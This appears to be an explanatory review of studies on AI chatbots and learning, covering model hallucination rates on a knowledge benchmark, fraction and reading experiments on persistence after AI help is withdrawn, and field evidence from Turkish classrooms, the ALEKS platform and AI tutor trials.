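When a model can't answer a question correctly, it can decline or give a wrong answer anyway. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer to 59% of such questions and GPT-6.2 Sol to 55%, both at maximum effort. At the other extreme, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists a rate of 4% for two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

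The company calls such wrong answers guesses, but some may instead repeat an error that was common in the training data, so the rate isn't a pure measure of willingness to guess. The rate is also a share of only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, not of all its answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, 79%, and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, it answered about 12% of the questions wrong, which works out to a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. It guesses about as readily as Astra when it doesn't know the answer, but it knows most of the answers on this test.

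A model can also do well by guessing less. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), Carbon had the best result on the test when it came out in October. A model also doesn't need much knowledge to decline to answer. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the list, at 8%.

The guessing rate matters most on questions that a model can rarely answer correctly, like the ones about films. Suppose a model can answer 10 out of 100 such questions. It would give wrong answers to about 53 of the other 90 if its guessing rate were 59%, and to about four if the rate were 4%. Under the ten-cent scheme, someone who copied every response, including each "I don't know", would lose an average of 4.3 cents per question at the 59% rate and gain 0.6 cents at the 4% rate.

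Google's models have changed a great deal in this respect. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy of any model it tested but a hallucination rate of 88%. The next version's rate was 38 percentage points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of that model's improvement to fewer hallucinations. Artificial Analysis has since replaced many of the questions, so the older rates aren't strictly comparable with the 4% on the current test, but new questions alone are unlikely to explain such a large fall.

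Models probably guess partly because developers have rewarded them for it. Marcoccia and colleagues cite *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a 2026 *Nature* paper by Adam Kalai and others. If a test counts only correct answers, a model loses nothing by guessing, just like a participant in Study 1a. Subtracting points for wrong answers gives developers a reason to train models to decline, although such models will also withhold some guesses that would have been right.

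None of the five studies gave people a chatbot that answered "I don't know" when it lacked the information, so it remains unclear how people would respond to one. On the film questions, a model that declined as readily as Gemini 4 Argon would often have given participants no answer to copy. Some people might then have declined too, while others might have guessed or opened a different chatbot. The highlighting experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues is mildly encouraging, since people caught more errors when the tool marked uncertain information. Researchers could test this directly by repeating Study 3 with two models that have equally little knowledge of films but differ in how often they guess.

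## Fraction exercises: giving up after help ends, and paying people to try

The film experiments measured what people did while they had AI advice. In 2026, two research teams used fraction arithmetic to study what happens after people lose it. One found that former AI users solved fewer problems than people who had never had a chatbot and, in two of three experiments, skipped significantly more. The other tested whether a reward for using less help, or feedback on their AI use, would make people do more of the work themselves. The reward was points with no cash value, so neither team tested the effect of paying people money to try.

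### Twelve problems with help and three without

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, which started with 3/5 + 1/4 and got harder. About half, chosen at random, had a chatbot beside the first 12 problems. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 and already had each problem and its solution, so a person could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The chatbot then disappeared, and everyone did the same last three problems alone. The instructions had mentioned that it wouldn't be available for some problems, but not which ones.

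People could skip any problem with one click. On the last three problems, former AI users solved 57% and skipped 20%, while people who never had the chatbot solved 73% and skipped 11%.

This comparison is unfair to the AI group, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. People without the chatbot had to solve those three themselves, while people with it could copy the answers. The exclusions therefore removed 41 of the 163 people without the chatbot (25%) but only 6 of the 191 with it (3%). If none of the excluded people could have solved any of the last three problems, including them would put both groups at about 55%. That assumption is extreme, since some of them could probably have solved one, but the first experiment is still weak evidence on its own.

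The second experiment, with 667 new people, fixed this problem. Everyone first did three easy problems without help, and the researchers excluded people who solved none of them. Together with the attention check, this removed 12% of the AI group and 13% of the comparison group. The comparison group also had a sidebar with worked solutions to the three easy problems. It disappeared at the same point as the AI group's chatbot, so both groups saw their screens change.

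With these changes, the gap in problems solved shrank from 16 percentage points to 6. It was still statistically significant, though the data were consistent with a gap of about 1 to 12 points. The difference in skipping was not significant.

The third experiment used reading questions like those on the SAT, an American college entrance test. After one easy question, 201 people answered five more with or without the chatbot, then three alone. The chatbot group again solved fewer of the last three and skipped more. The researchers also counted any answer within five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the texts that fast.

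| Last three problems | Solved | Skipped | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (fractions), AI earlier | 57% | 20% | 23% |
| First experiment (fractions), never AI | 73% | 11% | 16% |
| Second experiment (fractions), AI earlier | 71% | 10% | 19% |
| Second experiment (fractions), never AI | 77% | 7% | 16% |
| Third experiment (reading), AI earlier | 76% | 8% | 16% |
| Third experiment (reading), never AI | 89% | 1% | 10% |

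The last column is what remains after the other two. It matters because the paper's main measure, the share of problems solved, treats a skipped problem the same as a wrong answer. *Persistence Study Results*, a web page about an informal public rerun of the fraction task, makes this point and reports skips separately. In all three of the original experiments, roughly half of the gap came from former AI users skipping more problems, and half from their getting more wrong when they did try.

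Liu and colleagues also checked whether uneven drop-out could explain the later results. In the second experiment, they compared only people who had solved all three easy problems. Former AI users solved 78% of the last three problems, and the others solved 85%. In the third experiment, they removed the two lowest-scoring AI users, which made the groups equal in size, and a gap of 11 points remained. Both differences were still significant.

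### The people who asked for answers

At the end of the second experiment, the AI group reported how they had used the chatbot. Most of them (61%) had mainly asked for answers, 27% had asked for hints or clarifications, and 12% hadn't used it. Those who had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the last three problems and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications did about as well as the comparison group, solving 76% and skipping 5%.

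People chose for themselves how to use the chatbot, so this is only weak evidence that getting answers from it is harmful and getting hints is not. The people who ignored it solved 89% of the last three problems, compared with 77% in the comparison group. Both groups had done all the work alone, so those who ignored the chatbot were probably better at the task, or keener, from the start. Those who asked for answers may have been worse at it or less keen.

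The paper counters that the groups had similar skill and motivation at the start, because their results on the three easy problems didn't differ significantly. That is some evidence of similar skill but weaker evidence of similar motivation, because people skipped only about 1% or 2% of the easy problems, too few to show who would give up on a hard one.

Because people were assigned at random, the comparison group should include about the same share of people who would have asked for answers if they had been given a chatbot. That group as a whole solved 77% of the last three problems. If the chatbot made no difference to people who asked for hints or ignored it, the would-be answer-seekers in the comparison group must have solved about 75%. The actual answer-seekers solved 65%. On these assumptions, using the chatbot for answers lowered their solve rate by about 10 percentage points, and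 the other 2 points of their gap with the comparison group reflect differences that existed beforehand. The estimate is imprecise, and hints may well have had an effect of their own, but existing differences between people don't seem to explain the whole gap.

Other researchers found the same association in two problem-solving studies. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports that people who kept thinking for themselves while they had AI help did better alone afterward. According to the paper, the design can't show whether the thinking caused the better performance.

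### Less practice, lost help or lower motivation

Participants in all three experiments earned a flat fee of $2.60 or $3.40 for about 15 minutes, and the instructions stressed that payment did not depend on correct answers. Skipping problems lost them no money and let them finish sooner. The experiments therefore measured how hard people try when their only reasons are goodwill or interest. Both groups had the same weak incentive, so the difference between them supports the amplification view when little is at stake. It doesn't show whether the difference would persist in an exam or if correct answers earned a bonus.

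Lack of practice is the simplest explanation for the carry-over effect. Liu told Live Science (*10 minutes is all it takes*) that the concern is about "the productive struggle that builds skill over time", and someone who copies 11 answers gets very little of that. Practice probably mattered more than usual in the fraction experiments, because one of the last three problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, was identical to an earlier one. Someone who had worked it out by hand a few minutes before had an advantage over someone who had only copied the answer.

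Less practice could also explain some of the extra skips. In the second experiment, even the comparison group skipped about 1% of the easy problems and 7% of the last three. People evidently skip more when problems are harder for them, and problems are harder for people who haven't practiced the method. This suggests that skipping depends partly on ability, although Liu and colleagues treat it as a measure of persistence "independent of ability" because wrong answers carried no penalty.

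The reading results are harder to explain this way, because missing five practice questions is unlikely to make adults read much worse. But every question had the same form, asking how the author of one text would respond to another, so people who worked through five of them may have learned what to look for. A better test would measure practice directly. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of learning with logic puzzles, partly does this by separating how often people ask the AI for help from how much they still work on their own.

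Disappointment at losing the chatbot could also make people skip more. *Skinner's AI*, a critical blog post by flyingpenguin, argues that the experiments demonstrate withdrawal, and compares the participants to subjects in behaviorist experiments who stop responding when the rewards stop. If this is right, the gap should shrink after a few more problems or a night's sleep. The sidebar in the second experiment doesn't rule this out, because losing three worked solutions is a much smaller loss than losing a chatbot that does the whole exercise. Liu and colleagues suggest a similar mechanism, in which people who get answers in seconds come to expect every problem to be that quick, so ordinary work feels slow and tiring.

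A more general loss of interest could also explain the extra skipping. Fortune (2025) describes four experiments, published in *Scientific Reports*, in which 3,500 people did office tasks such as drafting an email or writing a performance review. People who moved from working with ChatGPT to working alone reported an 11% drop in intrinsic motivation (interest in the work for its own sake) and a 20% rise in boredom. This is consistent with the extra skipping, but people can be bored without giving up. Liu and colleagues add that people who never struggle with a problem may not learn what they are capable of, and so may expect to fail. They did not test either of their proposed mechanisms.

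All three explanations may be partly right, and an experiment that ends after three problems can't separate them. A second test the next day would help, because disappointment should have faded by then, while a lack of practice would still cause wrong answers. The public rerun instead has half of its participants write advice about learning from mistakes and plan what to do when a problem feels hard. If a few minutes of this reduced skipping, low motivation would be a likely cause of the skipping. The rerun's creator calls it a demonstration, not a serious replication, and people who volunteer to do fractions for fun are probably more persistent than most.

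It is also unclear whether the effect is specific to AI. Nobody in these experiments had an ordinary answer key, which would have made copying almost as easy. If people with an answer key gave up just as often, the cause would be easy access to answers in general. Chatbots would still matter because they provide answers to exercises that come without a key.

Not every study finds that people do worse after AI help ends. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites an experiment by Karny and colleagues in which people made a series of decisions as conditions changed. AI help improved their results while they had it, and the researchers detected neither a loss of skill nor a lasting benefit afterward.

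### Ten points, five points or one

Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, tried to reduce how much people relied on a chatbot for answers without restricting the chatbot. In August 2026, they had 704 people in the United Kingdom practice ten fraction problems, then take a six-problem test without AI. The test used new numbers, so nobody could reuse a remembered answer. Participants who had the chatbot during practice knew beforehand that the test would measure what they could do without it.

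The assistant gave hints by default and the complete answer only when people explicitly asked for it. A second AI model read each conversation and classified the most extensive help the person had requested. The researchers excluded the first practice problem and measured answer offloading as the share of the remaining problems on which people asked for the complete answer.

One group had no AI. The other four had the assistant and differed in whether they received a reward for using less help, feedback on their AI use, both or neither. With the reward, a correct answer on a practice problem earned:

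- 10 points if the person had used no AI or had asked only for guidance
- 5 points if they had asked for an intermediate result, such as the sum inside the brackets
- 1 point if they had asked for the complete answer

Without the reward, every correct answer earned 10 points, even if the person had copied it.

For feedback, an AI model wrote a short note after each practice problem, based on the person's conversations with the assistant. The note described how they had used the assistant, what this meant for their practice, and something to notice about their understanding. For example, it might point out that the assistant had done the working, so the person had practiced reading a solution rather than producing one. A bar below the text ran from "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant".

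| Group | People | Practice problems on which they asked for the answer | Test problems solved without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | – | 65% |
| AI only | 137 | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 144 | 13% | 67% |
| AI with reward | 138 | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 139 | 10% | 64% |

People who had the assistant with neither addition scored about 3 points lower on the test than people who had no AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. This doesn't contradict the finding by Liu and colleagues, because the data were consistent with anything from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 5, and the 6-point loss in the earlier experiment is well within that range. Maier and colleagues had chosen their sample size to detect an effect about one and a half times as large as that loss.

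The assistant may also have done less harm because people copied less from it. Only 39% of the AI-only group ever asked for a complete answer, while 61% of Liu's AI users said that getting answers was their main use of the chatbot. Maier and colleagues suggest that having to ask explicitly discouraged some people. Telling people in advance about the unaided test may also have reduced the harm, since it gave them a reason to practice. The first difference is more important on the amplification view and the second on the incentives view, but the experiments differed in too many ways to say how much either contributed.

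### How much the feedback helped

Maier and colleagues report their main results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a person who asks for the answer on half of the problems has odds of 1. The odds ratio for feedback was 0.47, which would reduce this person's odds to 0.47. They would then ask for the answer on 32% of the problems (0.47 ÷ 1.47) instead of 50%.

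The averages changed less than this, because about six in ten people never asked for a complete answer and so had nothing to cut back. Across the four AI groups, people without feedback asked for the answer on about 16.5% of problems, and people with feedback on about 11.5%. On the test, the odds ratio of 1.51 corresponds to an average improvement of about 5 percentage points, from 60% to 65%. People with feedback did as well as the group that practiced without AI, but no better, so the feedback may have undone a disadvantage of using the assistant.

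The results for answer offloading and the unaided test are both borderline. The researchers had decided in advance to use one-sided tests, but the stricter two-sided tests would give p-values of about 0.05 and 0.06, respectively.

Feedback didn't stop people from asking for a first answer, but it made them less likely to ask for the next one. About 38% of people who received only feedback asked for at least one answer, almost the same as in the AI-only group. After asking for one answer, people asked for the next 70% of the time without feedback and 56% of the time with it. The feedback seems to have interrupted a habit that was forming within a few minutes.

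It is less clear why they did. If feedback had taught people to judge their own skills better, they should have predicted their test scores more accurately, but they didn't. They may have realized that someone was recording how much they copied. Maier and colleagues anticipated this problem and instructed the model never to recommend using the AI less, because people might comply to please the researchers. Even so, someone who sees the bar move toward "Mostly the assistant" can probably guess which end the researchers prefer. A group that received equally long notes on another subject would have shown how much of the effect came from the feedback's content and how much from the pause.

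People also differed greatly in how often they asked for answers. Those who scored one point higher on a five-point measure of need for cognition, or how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, had about half the odds of asking for the answer to a given problem. People who felt more confident about doing fractions without AI also asked for fewer answers, while general trust in AI made no significant difference. This fits the idea that chatbots appeal most to people who already avoid effort. But the researchers didn't measure how many shortcuts each person takes without a chatbot, so the results don't show that chatbots widen the gap between these people and everyone else.

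### What the points were worth

Participants saw a running total of their points on the screen, but they couldn't exchange the points for anything, and their pay didn't depend on their score.

Within the game, however, the points strongly discouraged copying. People without AI solved 68% of the practice problems, so someone working alone at that level would average 6.8 points per problem, compared with 1 point for a copied answer. Hints didn't reduce the points earned, so a person trying to maximize points would ask for a complete answer only if they had less than a 10% chance of solving the problem even with hints. Someone who cared only about money and time would still copy every answer.

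The reward made participants much less likely to use the assistant at all on a given problem (odds ratio 0.39), so they clearly noticed it. But they didn't cut back mainly on complete answers, the only kind of help that sharply reduced the reward. If anything, they also asked for fewer hints, which didn't reduce it at all. The reminder above each problem may have contributed, because it listed the lower scores for partial results and complete answers but didn't mention that hints carried no penalty, which people had read only in the introduction. One participant asked for help "in the right direction so i easily earn 5 points", although a hint would have left all 10 points available.

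The paper concludes that the reward changed neither outcome, but the evidence for this is weak. The reward lowered the share of problems on which people asked for the answer by an estimated 3 percentage points, and the data are consistent with anything from a 7-point reduction to a slight increase. In a secondary analysis that averaged each person's results, the one-sided p-value was 0.0501, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Feedback lowered the share by an estimated 5 points, which is too close to the reward's 3 to establish that feedback works better. On the unaided test, the reward groups did about 3.5 points worse, which could easily be chance.

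Maier and colleagues suggest that incentives alone may not be enough to help learners regulate their use of AI. Their experiment supports this only for points that had no value outside the game, under a scheme that some people seem to have misunderstood. It therefore hardly tests whether incentives help. The result is still relevant to learning apps, many of which rely on points and badges. The researchers suggest linking points to money in future work.

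*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment in Argentina that did pay for performance. The researchers asked 1,174 adults to diagnose a business problem and write a reply to their boss, with or without an AI assistant. Participants could earn up to about $18 in gift cards, more than 15 hours' pay at the local minimum wage. When everyone later answered questions without AI, those who had used it did no worse than those who hadn't, and the less educated did slightly better.

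High stakes may have kept participants thinking while they had the tool. But the unaided questions were about the same business problem, so people whose assistant had helped them find its cause already knew part of the answer. This advantage could mask any loss of effort or skill. Cruces and colleagues also found that heavy AI users did substantially better on the later questions only if they had put sustained effort into the task, though these people may have been more capable to begin with.

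Repeating the second fraction experiment with a real bonus for each of the last three problems would test the incentives view more directly and help identify the cause of the carry-over effect. If former AI users give up because they are bored or disappointed, a bonus should reduce their skipping to the level of people who never had the chatbot. If they have missed practice, the bonus should lead them to attempt more problems, but they should still get more wrong than that group.

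## Mathematics homework: a field experiment and ten years of records

The adults who did fraction exercises online had little to gain from learning fractions, but school and college students practice mathematics to prepare for tests, so those who copy risk a poor grade or losing a place in a course. A field experiment in Turkey and ten years of records from an American learning platform suggest that many students copy anyway when a chatbot makes it easy, and that they learn less as a result. The experiment provides stronger evidence of cause and effect, but the records cover far more students over a much longer time.

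### A chatbot that gave answers and one that gave hints

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), published in PNAS in 2025, describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a large Turkish high school. The scores used here come from an earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. In the fall of 2023, about 50 classes in grades 9 to 11 had four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

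The researchers varied only how the classes practiced. Some had just their notes and textbook. Others had laptops with GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT that gave the answer when asked. The rest had GPT Tutor, which also ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 but had instructions to give hints and withhold the solution. Teachers had supplied it with correct solutions and a list of common mistakes.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
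|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook only | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

These scores account for students' earlier grades and differences between teachers and graders. GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% compared with the textbook group, but lowered exam scores by 17%. Exam scores were low to begin with, so the 17% drop was about 5 points out of 100, with an uncertainty range of 1 to 10 points. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores almost unchanged.

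The comparison between the two chatbots is a good test of an affordance. The school had placed students in ordinary classes at random, so the groups were similar on average, and they had the same topics, exam and marks at stake. The main difference was how easily they could get a finished answer. The group that could get answers did about five points worse on the exam, whereas the two groups should have learned about equally well if shortcuts depended only on incentives.

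But the chatbots also differed in accuracy. The researchers sent GPT Base the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of 57 practice problems, and only 51% of its replies were correct. Its users might have done worse on the exam because they had learned wrong methods from it, in which case their scores would be weak evidence about shortcuts.

To test this, Bastani and colleagues compared problems on which GPT Base was often wrong with problems on which it was usually right. The estimates imply that on a practice problem where its reasoning was always wrong, its users would score about 9 points lower than students with only a textbook, so many of them must have copied its answers. On the matching exam problems, faulty reasoning made no clear difference, although arithmetic slips may have had a small effect. The students therefore seem to have lost marks on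 the exam mainly because the chatbot did their practice for them, whether its answers were right or wrong.

Copying may even have improved students' grades. Practice and exam scores both counted toward the final grade, and GPT Base raised the average practice score by 13.7 points while lowering the average exam score by 5.4. It therefore raised a student's combined mark unless the exam made up more than 72% of it (13.7 ÷ (13.7 + 5.4)). Marks for practice answers do give students a reason to copy, as the incentives view holds, but the GPT Tutor classes were graded the same way and their exam scores barely fell. The incentive therefore did harm only where the tool let students copy answers.

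The students also misjudged how much they had learned. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had done worse on the exam, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better when they hadn't. This makes the problem harder to correct through incentives, because a student who wants a good exam grade has no reason to change a method that seems to be working.

There was little sign that the chatbots harmed some kinds of students more than others. Tests planned in advance found limited or no support for the idea that the effects varied between kinds of students. Both chatbots narrowed the spread of scores during practice, but the spread on the exam was about the same in all three groups. The experiment can't show how long the loss lasts, because students took each exam only minutes after losing the chatbot, as in the fraction experiments.

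### Word problems and graph problems

Outside experiments, students aren't randomly assigned to use chatbots, and they rarely tell their teachers when they use one. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for indirect signs of chatbot use in the records of ALEKS, an online mathematics platform with more than four million students a year. They analyzed 3.2 million learning interactions from mid-2015 to the fall of 2025, in courses from fifth grade to college algebra. ALEKS added no AI tutoring during this time, so any effect of AI must have come from tools that students used elsewhere.

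The method compares word problems with graph problems. A word problem, such as one about mixing two liquids, consists entirely of text, so a student can paste it into a chatbot and copy the answer back within seconds. A graph problem requires the student to read a plot and manipulate it on the ALEKS page, which was much harder to hand over to a chatbot. If students use AI to skip the work, the time they spend on word problems should fall relative to the time they spend on graph problems.

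One of the researchers sorted 100 randomly chosen problems by hand, and an AI model then sorted the rest. The model's sorting matched the researcher's on 86 of the 100. Sorting errors would probably make the difference between word problems and graph problems look smaller than it is, because they put some problems of each kind in the wrong group.

For each topic and each quarter of a year, the researchers took the average of the logarithm of students' learning time. They then fitted this equation:

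Yᵢₜ = δᵢ + τₜ + β × (Sᵢ × Tₜ) + uᵢₜ

Here Yᵢₜ is the average log time on topic i in quarter t. δᵢ gives each topic its own usual time, since some topics are harder than others. τₜ accounts for anything that affects every topic in the same quarter, such as a redesign of the website or a weaker group of students. Sᵢ is 1 for word problems and 0 for graph problems. Tₜ is zero before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and then rises by one each quarter, and uᵢₜ is the variation the equation doesn't explain. The main estimate is β, the amount by which log time on word problems changed each quarter relative to graph problems.

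For college students, β was −0.0284. To turn a change in log time into a percentage, one raises the number e (about 2.718) to that power. This gives 0.972, or a fall of 2.8% per quarter. Over eleven quarters, using the unrounded slope of −0.02844, the calculation is:

e^(11 × −0.02844) = e^(−0.313) ≈ 0.731

After eleven compounding falls of about 2.8%, students were therefore spending 26.9% less time on word problems than they would have if those times had changed at the same rate as times on graph problems. If ALEKS records time in seconds, the typical college student spent about seven and a half minutes on a topic, so a fall of 26.9% would save about two minutes.

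The change was much larger among older students:

| Students | Slope per quarter (β) | Change over eleven quarters | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 | −0.0012 | −1.3% | −8.8% to +6.7% |
| Middle school | −0.0086 | −9.0% | −14.9% to −2.9% |
| High school | −0.0341 | −31.3% | −37.3% to −25.4% |
| College | −0.0284 | −26.9% | −34.2% to −19.0% |

One would expect this pattern if chatbots are the cause, because older students do more of their work alone and have freer access to devices. Research on cheating also found similar differences between age groups before chatbots existed.

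The margins of error understate the uncertainty about the size of the fall, because they assume that the change built up at a constant rate. A model with a single drop in late 2022 gives only 10% for college students, because it averages the small early differences with the larger recent ones. A curve that bends downward fits the records better and gives 42%, but it implies that students first spent relatively more time on word problems for several quarters, which would be odd if they were starting to use AI. Newer AI systems that can read images and operate a browser may also help with graph problems, which would shrink the difference between the two kinds of problem and make the estimate too low.

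A more serious weakness is that college students' time on word problems was already rising relative to graph problems before ChatGPT, by about 0.7% a quarter. Adjusting for this trend makes the later fall larger, at 35.8%, but the trend also shows that the times can diverge for reasons unrelated to AI. Rismanchian and colleagues accept this and treat the learning times as supporting evidence, basing their main causal claims on the results of supervised tests.

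### Tests with and without a supervisor

Students might finish word problems sooner because they have become better at them, perhaps with help from a chatbot's explanations. To check this, the researchers looked at ALEKS PPL, a placement test that more than 400 American colleges use to decide which mathematics course new students can start with. Some students take it in a test center under a human supervisor, which is called proctoring, while others take it at home unsupervised.

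The data include 12.2 million response times from these tests. Without proctoring, students' time on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. With proctoring, the estimated change was almost zero, and the data rule out a change of more than about 3% in either direction. If students had simply become quicker at word problems, they should have been quicker in the test center too.

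These times come from tests, though, so the comparison isn't direct evidence about homework, which nobody proctored. It supports the idea that AI caused the 26.9% fall, but it can't show that supervision would have prevented the fall.

Proctoring also makes a chatbot harder to reach and makes students who use one more likely to be caught. The lost access matters most on the amplification view, and the risk of a penalty matters most on the incentives view. The test records can't separate these two effects. An experiment could, by letting all students take the test at home and telling half of them that they will have to explain their answers to an examiner afterward. All the students could still use a chatbot, but those expecting to explain their answers would risk much more by relying on it.

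The stakes in the placement test were high, because students who don't qualify for a course that counts toward their degree may take longer to graduate and pay more tuition. The checking rule from the first section predicts that people with so much to lose will take care to be right, and perhaps they did, by using a chatbot. High stakes encourage students to think only if thinking is the best way to get the reward, and a good chatbot may be more likely than honest work to get them a high score on a school-level mathematics test.

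### Faster work and weaker answers

The same test offers a rough measure of what students had learned. The software chooses most questions based on a student's earlier answers, which makes results hard to compare over time. But about one in 30 is an extra question that it assigns regardless of those answers. The researchers analyzed 6,698 answers to these extra questions from proctored tests between mid-2020 and the end of 2025.

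They used almost the same equation as before, but with the log of the odds of a correct answer in place of log time. The slope was −0.0260 per quarter, which means that over eleven quarters the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to a graph problem. If 60% of students would otherwise have got a question right, 53% would after this fall. The margin of error runs from a 2% fall in the odds to a 44% fall, so the loss could be large or almost negligible.

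In unproctored tests, by contrast, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem rose by 85%, which would increase the same 60% to about 74%. Students at home probably used chatbots during the test, so their scores rose whether or not they understood the questions.

Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use predicts both results, since a new curriculum or a change in who takes the test would move the two sets of scores in the same direction. But the two results could have separate causes. If students' reading skills had declined for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, their scores on word problems would fall in the test center without AI having any effect on their skills. Students at home could hide the same weakness with a chatbot and score higher.

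The timing is some evidence against this. Scores on the two kinds of question showed no clear tendency to diverge before ChatGPT, and the estimate hardly changes if the researchers leave out the quarters before mid-2021, though the comparison period that remains is short and unusual. The researchers also acknowledge that they never observed anyone using AI and that the homework records and placement tests cover different students, so they can't show that a particular student copied homework in the spring and then failed a question in the fall.

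Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and Rismanchian has interned there. It isn't obvious which result would suit the company. The researchers recommend more interactive problems, which ALEKS already has, but also warn that copied answers make the platform's estimates of what students know less reliable. They share the data only on request, which slows independent checks.

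Together, the records are good evidence that students use AI on unsupervised mathematics and moderate evidence that they know less as a result. The Turkish experiment makes the second claim more plausible because the researchers randomly assigned the chatbot and still found a loss.

### Students who report no more cheating than before

The best support for the incentives view comes from surveys of school students. Rismanchian and colleagues cite two, one by Victor Lee and colleagues (2024) and a follow-up by Ruishi Chen and colleagues (2026). Self-reported cheating was already common before ChatGPT and has stayed at about the same level since. If students are telling the truth, chatbots may have changed only the form of the shortcut, as in the first row of the first section's table of possible results.

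However, the share of students who cheat can stay the same while the amount of cheating rises. A survey that asks only whether students have cheated would miss a student going from copying one assignment a term to copying one a week. Other surveys, using methods designed to make embarrassing answers easier to give, found that between 20% and 34% of college students reported using AI to cheat. Rismanchian and colleagues point out that these surveys don't show whether the students did it once or all the time.

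Students may also disagree with their teachers about what counts as cheating. Someone who pastes a homework problem into a chatbot to see how to solve it, then copies the last line, may think of this as studying. Some students also hide their AI use. In an earlier study, Rismanchian and other colleagues examined the work of 70 undergraduates in a philosophy course and found that 20% relied heavily on chatbots for every written assignment. More than half of the students who showed clear signs of AI use denied it. The researchers inferred this use from the students' behavior and writing, so some of the denials may have been true.

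The homework records avoid these problems because response times don't depend on anyone's honesty. Students could get answers from classmates throughout the ten years, so the times before 2022 already reflect any copying from that period, and the drop after ChatGPT's release is a change from that baseline. The drop could exaggerate the change in cheating if pasting a problem into a chatbot is quicker than asking a friend, but it would be hard to explain if nothing had changed at all.

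The ALEKS researchers agree with the skeptics about incentives. They write that AI hasn't changed students' incentive to cheat but "has dramatically reduced the effort cost of acting on it". The Turkish experiment found something similar. Students wanted marks for little work long before they had chatbots, but many more could get them once they could ask a chatbot for the answer. The incentives view explains why students wanted to avoid the work, while the amplification view explains why that wish had a larger effect on their learning once they had chatbots.

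### AI tutors with opposite results

If the harm comes from easy answers, a tool that makes students do the work should avoid that harm and might even help them learn. Trials published in 2026 seem to have produced conflicting results on this, although they tested very different things.

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 students aged 13 or older in 12 Sierra Leonean schools. Half of the classes, chosen at random, used Guided Learning in about half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. Guided Learning is a mode of Google's Gemini chatbot that leads students through a topic with questions. In these lessons, the teacher introduced the topic, students worked on it in pairs with the chatbot, and the class then discussed what they had learned. The other classes had their usual lessons.

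On a test from an outside company, the Gemini classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. The margin of error is wide, from almost no gain to nearly half a standard deviation. Students asked mainly for direct answers in only 5% of their conversations, and the chatbot gave a direct solution in about 2% of its messages.

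Students who were already good at mathematics benefited most from the chatbot. This would be surprising if the main danger of such tools were making careful students careless, but it also means the chatbot did less for the students who most needed help.

An AI assistant appeared to do harm at the University of Maryland. In the fall of 2025, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 students and 30 instructors for *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. (The lead researcher, Jing Liu, is not the Liu of the fraction experiments.) Half of the instructors, chosen at random, added a chatbot that could draw on the course materials to their course pages. Within the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections with the chatbot, and students in those sections took part much less in online activities such as quizzes and discussions.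 The October 2026 version of the paper, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, suggests that the tutor may displace other learning activities.

However, Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, quotes the paper's own figures showing that only about 15% of the students with access ever opened the chatbot, and about 40% of those did so just once. Across all courses, grades fell by an estimated 0.29 standard deviations. If that drop came entirely from the students who used the chatbot, their grades must have fallen by almost two standard deviations (0.29 ÷ 0.15), enough to take someone from the middle of a class to the bottom 3%. A few questions about course material are very unlikely to cause such a large drop.

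Liu's team might still be right about an indirect effect, since an official chatbot could have encouraged students to use ChatGPT or other tools that the study didn't record. But chance is at least as plausible an explanation. Instructors set the grades in their own courses, and with only 15 instructors on each side, a few strict graders or a few who assigned fewer online activities could produce large differences. The trial is weak evidence that AI tutoring makes students learn less, and Bartanen considers the paper's main claims unsupported at best.

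The trials therefore differ in more than their results:

| | Sierra Leone | University of Maryland |
|---|---|---|
| Where students used the chatbot | In lessons that teachers had planned | In their own time, if they wanted to |
| Share who used it | 69% for at least 12 hours | About 15% at least once |
| Usual style of reply | Questions and hints | Direct answers |
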